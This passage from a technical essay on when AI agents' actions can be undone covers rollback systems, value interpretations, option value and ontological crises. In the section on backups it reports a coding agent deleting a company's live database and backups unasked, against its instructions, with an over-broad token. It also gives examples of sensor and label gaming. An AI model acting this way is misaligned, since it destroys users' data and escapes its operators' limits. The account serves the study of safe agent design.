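*Revisable by Design* separates an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a version of an agent's entire long-term memory after every write, and a user can ask in ordinary language to restore an earlier one. It doesn't try to undo payments or other effects on outside services.

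*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a record of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. An exact return would be less useful, because an agent with no memory of its failed attempt might well repeat it. The goal is therefore to restore the files but leave the agent's memory changed.

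Restoring only the agent can do harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, a later step fails, and a program returns the agent to a point before the payment. The bank still has the money, but the agent's memory shows the invoice as unpaid. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the agent may then write a slightly different request, which the server treats as a new one. It cites a security analysis that demonstrated double payment in this way. Planarian, one of the systems it compares, restores local files from a saved copy and runs recorded compensating actions for everything else, which works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

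### Deleting a file

A deleted computer file can be easier or harder to recover than an agent expects. On many computers, deleting a file removes its entry from the *file system*, the index of where each file is stored, and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. An agent that lists the folder won't see the file and may conclude that it is gone for good, but a recovery program that reads the disk directly might still find it.

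An agent that wrongly concludes a deleted file is lost can cause the loss, because it has no reason to stop writing to the disk, and anything it writes may overwrite the contents. Many solid-state drives also clear freed space by themselves soon after a deletion. The risk is reversed for someone who deleted a medical record to keep it private, because the contents may still be recoverable even if the folder is empty.

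If there is a saved copy, restoring the file brings back some things and not others:

| What has to be the same as before | Does restoring a saved copy achieve it? |
|---|---|
| The contents | Yes, if the copy is complete |
| The contents, permissions and timestamps | Only if the copy and the restoring program preserve all of them |
| The contents, with colleagues' later work intact | Not if the copy overwrites that work |
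| Nobody outside has read the file | No, if somebody already has |

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to colleagues' work when an agent's edit is undone. An agent edited a text file, and in some cases someone else changed it afterwards. Restoring the whole saved copy always brought back the original contents but erased the other person's changes. A program that merged the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Returning to the earlier state was therefore the wrong goal whenever someone had since done useful work on the file.

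Waghmare and Sufi found that undoing the creation of a database table by deleting it could also delete a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a before-and-after comparison would pass this as a perfect undo. In another test, the undo left behind an empty internal table that the database had created for automatic numbering. Most users would consider the database restored, but an exact comparison would show a difference. In Git, a program that records versions of code, the documented way to undo a commit didn't fully restore an unfinished merge, so Waghmare and Sufi's own label for that command was too optimistic in this case.

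### A backup in the same place

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds.

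PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only "staging", a separate testing environment. The agent hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume. A language model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one describes an ordinary mistake about dynamics. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent's instructions also prohibited destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Such a rule protects a system only if the agent follows it and recognises which actions it covers. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave it broad permissions.

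The newer backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so they disappeared with the data. In a model that lists "database" and "backup" as two separate things, losing the database is reversible because the backup remains. A model that also records where each is stored shows that one command removes both. If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 when the losses are independent, but 1 in 100 when the only danger is the deletion of a volume that holds both.

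PocketOS still had a usable backup, but it was three months old, so Crane's team had to rebuild more recent bookings from payment records, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Because these records weren't copies of the database, a world model that covered only storage volumes and backups would have omitted this means of recovery. For a customer who wanted a car on Friday, a booking rebuilt from an email was as good as the original, but Techzine reports that the team couldn't fully recover the missing months.

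## Choosing a state space when several value interpretations are open

A booking rebuilt from an email was good enough for a PocketOS customer, but a tax inspector might need to know when the company first recorded the booking. An agent that doesn't know which of these purposes its employer had in mind has two value interpretations, each with its own rule for which states count as the same. It can keep one detailed model of what could happen and treat each interpretation as a way of grouping that model's states. It has to choose a grouping before it can tell whether it could undo an action.

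### A cup, a plate and a repair kit

Suppose a woman asks her household robot to look after her grandmother's china. The robot finds a cup and a plate. Only one of them belonged to her grandmother, and the robot doesn't know which. Its *credence*, or degree of confidence, is 0.6 that it was the cup and 0.4 that it was the plate. The robot could save time by taking a shortcut that would break both pieces. It has enough glue to mend either piece but not both, and the woman would accept a mended piece as equal to the old one.

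The robot's fine model records whether the cup is whole, whether the plate is whole and whether the kit is unused. If only the cup matters, all states with a whole cup form one cell, whatever has happened to the plate. If only the plate matters, states are grouped by the plate's condition instead. The kit doesn't affect the grouping under either interpretation, because the owner doesn't value glue for its own sake.

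The robot could follow any of these rules:

- *Common refinement*: two states count as the same only if every interpretation treats them as the same.
- *Common coarsening*: two states count as the same if at least one interpretation merges them, or if a chain of such merges links them.
- *Separate tests*: the robot tests reversibility once for each interpretation, then either requires a unanimous verdict or weights the verdicts by credence.
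- *Best predictive model*: the robot keeps whichever differences help it predict what will happen.
- *Preference-derived states*: the robot works out which differences might matter from somebody's choices between sets of options.

The first three already disagree about the shortcut:

| Rule | What counts as being back | Can the robot undo the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Common refinement | Cup and plate both whole | No |
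| Common coarsening | Any state at all | Yes, without doing anything |
| Separate test for the cup | Cup whole | Yes |
| Separate test for the plate | Plate whole | Yes |

The common coarsening merges all the states because equivalence is transitive. If only the cup matters, "both whole" is equivalent to "only the cup whole". If only the plate matters, "only the cup whole" is equivalent to "neither whole", since the plate is broken in both. So "both whole" becomes equivalent to "neither whole", although they differ under each interpretation. All the states end up in a single cell, so this rule doesn't forbid the robot from doing anything.

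A robot that chose its states purely for prediction would record how much glue is left but might not record whose cup it was, because a difference can matter a great deal while having hardly any physical effects. However, the common refinement of the value interpretations leaves out the kit, so the robot has to add it to its model.

### What the common refinement guarantees

If an action is reversible on the common refinement, it is reversible under every interpretation. Suppose such an action leads from state s to state s′. Because it is reversible on the common refinement, some policy takes the agent from s′ to a state t in the same cell as s. Every interpretation treats states in the same cell as the same, so the policy brings the agent back under each of them.

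This is the earlier result about splitting cells, applied to all the interpretations at once. The proof also shows that a single policy serves them all, and this is what the separate tests don't establish. The two conditions differ in the order of "some" and "every":

- Reversible on the common refinement: some policy restores what matters under every interpretation.
- Reversible under each interpretation: for every interpretation, some policy restores what matters under it.

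The shortcut meets the second condition but not the first. One policy mends the cup and another mends the plate, but each uses up the glue that the other needs.

The two conditions can give different results only if the interpretations cut across each other. When the interpretations are nested, as texts and sheets were for the clerk, their common refinement is the finest of them, so a test under that one covers the rest.

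An action that is irreversible on the common coarsening is also irreversible under every interpretation, by the result about splitting cells. For example, if somebody burns the only copy of a letter, both the text and the paper are gone. This rule can't be used to approve actions, but it can identify losses that nobody disputes, although it wouldn't identify any in the example of the cup and the plate.

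The same shortage of glue can arise over several actions even when there is only one interpretation. Suppose both pieces matter. A robot that breaks the cup could mend it, so it counts this as reversible. If it leaves the cup broken and later breaks the plate, it could mend the plate and return to the state just before the second accident, so it counts that as reversible too. The robot now has two broken pieces and one kit, which has enough glue to mend only one of them.

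### When the robot learns which piece matters

Whether separate tests are good enough depends on when the robot finds out whose china it was. If the owner tells it before it has to use the kit, it mends the right piece. If the glue will harden tonight and she comes home tomorrow, its best plan is to mend the cup, and it restores the right piece with probability 0.6:

| What the robot knows when it uses the kit | Probability that the right piece ends up whole |
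|---|---|
| Which piece matters | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 |
| Only the credences | max(0.6, 0.4) = 0.6 |

The unanimous verdict "reversible" is therefore correct in the first case and wrong in the second. If the robot has a chance r of hearing from the owner in time, it restores the right piece with probability 0.6 + 0.4r. If that probability must be at least 95%, the robot can take the shortcut only when r is at least 0.875.

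Attainable utility preservation also tests goals separately. It measures how much an action changes the agent's best achievable score on each goal in a set, then averages the changes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) motivates the method with a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers gave it the wrong reward. Correcting the reward afterward doesn't restore the equipment. With the kit still in the drawer, "cup whole" and "plate whole" each remain almost fully attainable, so the penalty for the shortcut is close to zero, which is right only if a correction arrives before the robot uses the glue.

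Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, make the assumption explicit. In their model, a person knows the true goal and reveals it at some later time, which the agent can't influence. They compare this to a driver without a passenger, who waits where she can quickly reach a range of likely customers. If the chance of hearing the true goal is p at each step, the agent does best by acting as if each state s were worth

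(1 − p) × average of R(s) + p × average of V(s)

until then, with future steps discounted accordingly. R(s) is the reward that a candidate goal gives for being in s, V(s) is the best total score the agent could achieve for that goal starting from s, and both averages run over the candidate goals in proportion to their probabilities. The second term represents the agent's ability to serve whichever goal turns out to be right. If the truth never comes, p is zero and the second term disappears, so the agent can't do better than pursue the average of the candidate goals. For the robot, this means mending the cup.

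A real robot can often ask people what they want. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, note that people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. They want an agent to start on useful plans and pause when its next action would destroy option value. Their agent therefore plans without the impact penalty and subtracts it when choosing each action. The penalty is the average loss in what the agent could achieve under each candidate reward, ignoring gains.

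This rule would let the robot break the china but stop it before it used the glue. Gluing the cup rules out mending the plate, so if a whole piece is worth 1, the penalty is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Pausing then to ask makes sense if the owner is in the next room. If nobody can answer before the glue hardens, the robot should have stopped at the shelf, but a test based only on the attainable score for each goal would not have stopped it there.

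### The price of each added interpretation

The common refinement gets stricter as the list of interpretations grows, because each addition can only split cells. Suppose each interpretation makes 5% of the robot's useful actions irreversible, independently of the others. Then at most 60% of the actions remain reversible with 10 interpretations, 8% with 50, and 0.6% with 100. The true figures may be lower, because some actions are reversible under each interpretation separately but irreversible under the common refinement, as the shortcut was.

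In return, the common refinement protects the robot against mixtures of the interpretations on its list. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider an agent with two conflicting sources of information about what a person wants. Each source may be right about some features and wrong about others, so they argue that the agent should take every combination of the two seriously. In the china example, the cup and the plate could both have been the grandmother's. The robot's separate tests for "only the cup" and "only the plate" miss this possibility, but the common refinement covers it because it requires both pieces to be whole.

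The paper also gives an example in which what a person wants may lie between two interpretations. Alice, a traveler, says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. She can pay $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. Choosing the shortest or the cheapest flight would rule out the two in the middle, but someone who cares about both time and money might well want one of those, so the assistant should ask before it books. An assistant whose states record both price and duration can represent any trade-off between them.

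An agent can avoid unnecessary caution by asking its user questions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh start from the strict position that a safe agent should change only features its user has explicitly permitted it to change. This is close to using the common refinement of every interpretation the user hasn't yet ruled out. The agent then asks about some of the remaining features. In a companion paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, it asks about as few as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Each answer removes interpretations, which lets the agent merge cells again, and the robot with the china needs to ask only one question to do this.

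### Scanning and pulping an archive

Suppose an archive could scan its papers and pulp them. This would save 10 units of storage cost if the archive does it now, or 9 if it waits until it knows whether the physical papers matter. If they do matter, pulping them causes a loss of 100. Let p be the probability that they matter. The expected results are

pulp now: 10 − 100p

wait: 9 × (1 − p)

The second line has no loss in it because an archive that waits will keep the papers if they turn out to matter. Waiting is better when

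9 − 9p > 10 − 100p, that is, when p > 1/91

which is about 1.1%.

| Probability that the papers matter | Pulp now | Wait | Keep for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 8.91 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 8.55 | 0 |
| 20% | −10 | 7.2 | 0 |

An archivist who compared only pulping the papers now with keeping them forever would pulp them at any probability below 10%. Between 1.1% and 10%, she would destroy papers she should have kept a while longer. At 5%, the chance to learn first is worth 3.55 units.

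*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds the same pattern for an animal or robot that moves toward one of two rewards while making noisy observations of how good one of them is. Delay is often optimal when the rewards are hard to tell apart at first and the penalty for waiting is small.

If the archive has only a probability r of ever learning the truth, and otherwise pulps the papers later without knowing it, the threshold rises to 1/(91r), or about 2.2% when r = 0.5. The formula holds as long as the result is below 9%, because above that an archive that had learned nothing would do better to keep the papers.

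An agent whose states record only texts cannot reason this way. In its model, a scan with the original and a scan without it are the same state, so pulping the original changes nothing. The agent gains 10 by acting now and 9 by waiting, so it acts now. Its designers may believe there is a 5% chance that the paper matters, but the model has no pair of states to which that probability could apply. An agent that uses the common coarsening has the same problem, because the common coarsening of "texts matter" and "papers matter" is the model of texts.

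An agent can avoid this without being as strict as the common refinement would require. It can use the refinement to describe situations, which distinguishes the paper from the scan, and still decide whether to act by weighing the interpretations. Recording a difference does not by itself rule out any action, but it takes memory and computing time. These demands grow quickly, because 20 interpretations that each divide the states in two can produce over a million cells.

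The British government faced this decision in December 2023, when the Ministry of Justice proposed to digitise wills proved since 1858 and then destroy the originals, except those of notable people. According to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *Proposals to destroy original wills overturned after public outcry*, storing the 110 million documents costs £4.5 million a year, or about four pence each. The Gazette's *Proposal to destroy original wills dropped* reports that lawyers valued the paper for forensic analysis in disputed cases, and that others raised concerns about scanning errors, obsolete file formats and cyberattacks. Critics also considered it elitist and impractical to save only the wills of the famous. The government withdrew the proposal on 8 January 2025, according to the Royal Historical Society's *Ministry of Justice abandons plans to digitise and destroy print copies*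 (2025).

A lawsuit can show that the paper of a particular will matters but, unlike in the calculation, no event will ever show that the paper of all the others doesn't. *Save Our Wills*, in the London Review of Books, similarly points out that nobody can know what uses scholars will have for the ink and paper. The ministry might therefore wait forever without collecting the 9. If no news is coming, waiting means keeping the papers for good, and the threshold goes back up to 10%, or higher as storage costs mount. An archive that plans to wait should decide in advance what evidence, or how many years without any, would be enough to stop waiting.

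### Deriving states from choices

In all these examples, somebody supplied the list of interpretations. Economists have found a way to derive such a list from a person's choices. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of somebody who must decide now which menu she will order from at a dinner several months away. If she already knew what she would want, she would judge a menu by its best dish alone. If she prefers a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with either one alone, she must think she might want the fish and might want the steak.

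If the owner of the china were unsure which piece she would care about, her choices could reveal the same kind of uncertainty. Suppose a shop sells one kit that mends cups, one that mends plates, and one that mends either but works only once. If she will pay more for the third kit than for either of the others, she acts as if both interpretations of what she values were open.

Kreps assumes that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one. He also assumes that if some extra options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. He proves that a person who chooses consistently in this way acts as if she had a set of possible future tastes and valued a menu x at

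V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s)

Here U(b, s) is how much she would like option b if her taste turned out to be s. The "max" is the value of the best option on the menu for that taste, and the sum is over all tastes.

The tastes come from the choices themselves. The first step is to add to a menu every option that would bring it no extra value. *Closure operators* (2022), which restates the theorem, calls this kind of step a *closure*. Each closed menu that leaves out some option gives a possible taste, under which any option outside the menu would be an improvement. The menu "mend the cup" is already closed, because adding "mend the plate" would make it more valuable, so it gives a taste for the plate. Likewise, "mend the plate" gives a taste for the cup.

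The choices also determine which outcomes belong together. If neither of two outcomes adds value to a menu that contains the other, every taste in the set ranks them equally, and the agent can put them in one cell. The resulting partition is a common refinement of all the tastes.

In Kreps's formula, the "max" is inside the sum, so the person learns her taste before she picks an option. The derived state space therefore assumes the condition that made separate tests safe. If a robot has to use the glue before it learns anything, the sum should be inside the "max".

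A more basic problem is that choices between menus can fit different lists of tastes. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who simply prefers longer menus and has three possible options. Either of these lists explains her choices:

| Option | First list: tastes 1, 2, 3 | Second list: tastes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| b₂ | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| b₃ | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three options are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the first list, and 3, 5 and 6 with the second. Both lists rank the menus in the same order, but they have no taste in common, because every taste on the first list treats two of the options as equal and no taste on the second does. An agent that wanted to know which outcomes each interpretation merges would get contradictory answers from the two lists.

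Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries. If a menu contains b₁ and a coin toss between b₂ and b₃, adding a coin toss between b₁ and b₂ leaves its value at 5 under the first list but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second. The person's reaction to the addition shows which list is wrong. Dekel and colleagues prove that only one list is possible if, under every future taste, a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Such a list exists if the person neither gains nor loses from being able to pick at random among the items on a menu, and some technical conditions hold. A later corrigendum by Dekel, Lipman and colleagues showed that the original paper's conditions on a person's choices were too weak for two of the three kinds of formula it covers, and supplied stronger ones.

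Their version also allows for people who prefer fewer options. A writer may want her diaries burnt so that nobody, including herself, is tempted to publish them. Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse excludes this preference. An agent that preserved the diaries to keep her options open would act against her wishes.

The method suits people who are unsure of their own future tastes. The owner of the china may already know hers, because she probably knows which piece was her grandmother's. Her choices would then reveal one taste, but the robot hasn't seen her make them. If researchers applied the method to the robot's own choices, they would recover the uncertainty its designers built in. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), in reviewing this literature, notes that even a clear preference for flexibility can have two sources. A person may expect her tastes to change, or she may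 expect to learn a fact before she chooses. The robot could look for a fact itself, perhaps in old family photographs, but only the owner can tell it about her tastes.

### Far-fetched interpretations

Requiring unanimity lets any one interpretation rule out an action, however unlikely that interpretation is. If a robot thought there was even a slight chance that the grandmother had treasured the dust on the shelf, it could never clean there. A robot whose list includes every conceivable interpretation can't do anything, which was the problem with Armstrong's yellow light.

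The robot does better to add up the credences of every interpretation under which an action is irreversible and compare the total with its limit. If it instead ignored every interpretation with a credence below, say, 1%, its verdict would depend on how finely the archivist divides the list. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the archive's paper matters, and the archivist splits this into ten possible uses for the paper, each with a credence of 0.5%. With the 1% cutoff, the robot would ignore all ten. Adding them up gives 5% however the archivist divides the list.

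A limit of this kind still takes no account of how bad the loss would be. The archive calculation does, and with a loss of L instead of 100, waiting is better when

p > 1/(L − 9)

The threshold is 1.1% for a loss of 100, 0.1% for a loss of 1,000 and about one in a million for a loss of a million. Weighting by credence therefore prevents far-fetched interpretations from deciding the outcome only if there is a limit on the size of the loss. Without a limit, anyone who wants to stop the pulping can describe an interpretation under which the loss is large enough to stop it.

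Some rules don't use credences at all. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) explains two of them. The worst-case rule chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. *Minimax regret* first works out, for each possible truth, how much worse an action does than the best action would have done, and then chooses the action for which the largest such shortfall is smallest. In the archive, the results are:

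| Action | If the papers matter | If they don't | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulp now | −90 | 10 | 90 |
| Wait | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Keep for good | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The worst-case rule ranks waiting and keeping the papers for good equally, because the worst result of each is 0. Minimax regret ranks waiting well ahead. Now suppose someone suggests that the papers may carry a mould that will ruin the rest of the collection, a loss of 500, unless the archive pulps them today. Waiting then has a possible regret of 501, so minimax regret selects pulping now, whether the probability of mould is one half or one in a billion.

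Minimax regret may be more useful for choosing questions than for choosing actions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses it to focus questions on the parts of a reward function that make the most difference. Here it would direct the archivist to the mould, a possibility that a laboratory test could rule out.

### Comparing losses under different interpretations

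The archive calculation puts storage costs and lost papers on the same scale. This is harder to justify when the interpretations use different ontologies, so that losses are measured in texts under one, in sheets under another and in evidence for lawsuits under a third. Unanimity needs no common scale, because it requires only a yes or no under each interpretation. The credence-weighted total doesn't need one either. But an agent that weighs expected losses, looks for the worst case or minimises regret has to know whether losing a sheet is worse than losing a text.

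The owner's choices don't automatically provide a scale. Suppose she values the cup kit at 0.6, the plate kit at 0.4 and the kit that mends either at 1. She may think there is a 60% chance that she will care about the cup and a 40% chance that she will care about the plate, with each piece worth 1:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1

Or she may think the two equally likely but care more about the cup:

0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1

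Both explanations give every kit the same value. Dekel and colleagues point out that when tastes vary from state to state, we can always change the probabilities and rescale the utilities to compensate. A robot that inferred a credence of 0.6 from her choices and multiplied it by its own estimate of the loss might therefore count the same information twice.

Additional evidence can separate the two explanations. Ahn and Sarver (2013) show that choices between menus, combined with records of what people later pick from them, determine both the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities. If the owner ends up mending the cup half the time, the second explanation is right. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) instead examines how a person's choices between menus change with her information. Dekel and colleagues suggest using something that the person values equally whatever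 her taste turns out to be, such as money. The owner could then state how much she would pay to avoid each loss.

Money works best as a measure of loss when one person values the losses under all the interpretations. In the wills example, the losses would fall on historians, heirs and taxpayers, and a pound may be worth more to some of them than to others. Money also doesn't suit someone who thinks no payment could make up for the loss.

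Another option is to score each interpretation from 0 for its best outcome to −1 for its worst. This always produces a common scale, but it gives trivial interpretations as much weight as serious ones. If someone cares only that the boxes in the archive face forward, turning one around would count as much for them as destroying every will would for a historian.

Often the agent doesn't need an exact exchange rate. At a probability of 5%, waiting is better than pulping now for any loss above 29 units, about three times the storage saving. Even if the archivist has no idea whether the papers are worth 100 or 10,000, she only has to judge whether losing them would be at least three times as bad as paying to store them.

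## When the world model itself is replaced

The archivist could weigh "texts matter" against "papers matter" because her model contained both scans and sheets. But an agent may learn that even its most detailed model was wrong, perhaps after using that model to judge an action reversible. If no state in the new model clearly corresponds to the state the agent left, the agent has to decide what "getting back" meant before it can tell whether getting back is still possible.

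### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is a utility function over the states of its ontology. If the agent replaces that ontology, its goal may have no definite meaning in the new one. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum ontology that contains no atoms, it can't evaluate any plan until it has translated the goal. A sameness relation such as "as warm as before" also needs translating, because it groups arrangements of atoms.

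Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a sensor reading is only a proxy for what designers care about. An agent meant to keep a thermometer at 20 degrees could put it in a cup of warm water instead of heating the room.

He instead looks for two maps between the models. One, f, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and the other, g, turns each old state into a distribution over new ones. To test them, a program starts from a new state, translates it with f, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back with g. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The program runs the same test in the opposite direction, and also checks that a state and its translation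 lead the agent to expect the same observations. If every test matched exactly, each model could simulate the other.

The program measures mismatches by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when a prediction Q equals the true distribution P and grows as Q gives less probability to what P makes likely:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

It then searches for the f and g that minimise the total

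Σ over actions [D(T₁‖g T₀ f) + D(T₀‖f T₁ g)] + D(A₁‖A₀ f) + D(A₀‖A₁ g)

T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' transition probabilities for an action, and A₀ and A₁ are their observation probabilities. Each D sums the divergences over all starting states. "g T₀ f" means applying f, then the old model's transition, then g.

### A corridor with one place too many

De Blanc tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It believes that the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. The search found several solutions that small changes couldn't improve, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

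| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with weight 0.503, 3 with weight 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The fit is poor in the middle. A step right from new place 3 always leads to new place 4, but predicting through the old model gives that result a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36, where 0.715 is the weight g assigns to new place 4 when mapping from old place 3. The divergence for this step is ln(1/0.36), or about 1.02.

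De Blanc doesn't discuss reversibility, but his numbers show how replacing the model can affect the judgment "I can get back to where I stood". If an agent at old place 2 translates that place into the new model and back, it gets old place 2 with weight 0.851, with most of the remaining weight on old place 3. The new middle place returns as itself with a weight of only 0.276, and the right end with a weight of 1.

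These weights express uncertainty about which place the agent should walk to, not its chances of walking back, since it can walk to any of the five places. In the old model, place 2 was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new model, place 2 is still one step from the left end, but the middle place is now two steps from the right end. If an agent started at place 2, walked to the right end and then took two steps left, following its old model, it would stop one place short of where it began.

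The goal survives the change because the translated utility function gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to everywhere else. An agent that steps away from the right end can therefore still step back to what it valued, even though it is now unclear what counts as an exact return to a position in the middle of the corridor. This fits Turner's claim that people's sense of what is a big deal can survive a change in their view of what the world is made of.

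The corridor is a favourable case, however, because the right end looks different from every other place. If the goal had been to stand at old place 2, the translated goal would give 1 to new place 2 and 0.503 to the middle. That is sensible if the agent's owner wanted it near the left end, but not if she wanted it two steps from the right end. The method uses only the structure of the two models, which doesn't include her reason for choosing the goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it works only for a certain class of ontologies and takes too much computation for large ones.

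### Features that come apart

The two descriptions of place 2 always agreed in the old model but disagree in the new one. Armstrong, who devised the bucket example, calls such breakdowns *model splintering* when somebody has defined a goal in terms of the features involved. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the old concept into the new model. Armstrong explains in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that some concepts have one natural extension and others have several. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car, but the old idea of temperature can be extended in at least two ways, to the physicist's quantity or to how hot or cold people feel.

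Suppose a robot airs a room and then has to restore its temperature. If it heats the room to 20 degrees but leaves a draught, the thermometer shows the old reading, but the people in the room feel colder than before. As long as the robot's model had no draughts in it, "the same temperature" had one meaning and the airing was reversible. Under a new model that includes draughts, the phrase could mean the same thermometer reading or the same felt warmth. The robot now needs to know which one its owner meant, and she may never have had to choose between them.

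Armstrong gives the example of an AI system that learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. Its reward depends on the label. Later it becomes able to change the writing, and the word and the smile no longer go together. If a smile fades and the system writes "happy" on the picture again, it has restored the word but not the smile.

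Further observations can reveal which features can vary separately. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see the top and bottom digits as two features, but a program could classify the images equally well by any single curve. If it also sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom can vary separately. If it instead sees digits made of mismatched left and right halves, it learns to separate the halves. An agent can use such evidence to decide which cells to consider splitting, though the evidence doesn't show which of the separated features anyone values.

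The rules for combining value interpretations apply only to interpretations already on the list. Armstrong thinks getting the right extrapolation onto that list is harder than choosing it from the candidates. If a system is undecided between making videos of happy people and making people happy, he considers most of the problem solved. He regards asking a person as a stopgap for current systems, and the cautious combination of several candidates as "more a placeholder than a full method". Combining candidates fails when two of them have opposite goals.

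Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that new features appear constantly. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps reaching new lengths. In principle, someone who wants a high bank balance today might want a low one after the next block. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour suggests them. When Filan asked how to program this, Armstrong suggested favouring extrapolations that are simple and those that fit people's views about how their preferences should behave. This is a reasonable way to discard the blockchain, but it relies on information about what people value.

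### Distinctions nobody has thought of

During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. A doctor would have thought this reversible, because he could empty the bowls. But mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever, and emptying the bowls could not bring back patients who had died of it.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, use this example in a theory of how beliefs should change as people become aware of more possibilities. The theory works with scenarios, each of which specifies what every available act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences make 2² = 4 scenarios. If someone discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9, including the original four. If she discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old scenario splits in two. She may also discover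 a link between an act and a consequence that she knew about but thought could not go together. Each kind of discovery can change a verdict on reversibility:

| Discovery | Example from Karni and Vierø | How a verdict can change |
|---|---|---|
| An act | Sound recording | People can hear a speech again after the speaker has finished |
| A consequence | Syphilis, new to Europeans after Columbus | An act has a lasting harm that nobody had included among its risks |
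| A link | Bowls of water and yellow fever | Emptying the bowls no longer counts as undoing what they did |

The doctors already cared about their patients, so the bowls didn't require them to value anything new. They were wrong about the dynamics. An agent that discovers a new consequence also has to decide how much that consequence matters.

According to Karni and Vierø, the relative probabilities of the old scenarios should stay the same after a discovery. Suppose an agent thinks an undo works with probability 0.95 and fails with probability 0.05. It then learns of a third outcome, in which the undo works but causes other damage, and gives it a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the first two outcomes fall to 0.76 and 0.04, which keeps their ratio at 19 to 1. If the agent requires at least a 90% probability of a clean undo, the action no longer meets that requirement.

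The theory doesn't supply the figure of 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence, but the agent still lacks the number that changed its verdict. The fixed ratio also assumes that the discovery casts no doubt on the old scenarios. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) therefore generalise the result to discoveries that rule out some of those scenarios.

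An unforeseen possibility is different from one to which an agent gives zero probability. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, suggest that merely hearing "this might or might not happen" can change the decision of someone who hadn't thought of the possibility. In their example, a person can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. The investment pays 10, or loses 100 if there is a revolution, while the other choices never pay more than 8. If she thinks only about the weather, each of her two states, "rain" and "no rain", covers both revolution and no revolution. If she implicitly assumes that there will be no revolution, investing looks best in both states. One approach they survey attaches both results, −100 and 10, to each of her states, much as a range of probabilities kept the locked cabinet's two cases apart,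 but whoever attaches them must already know about the −100.

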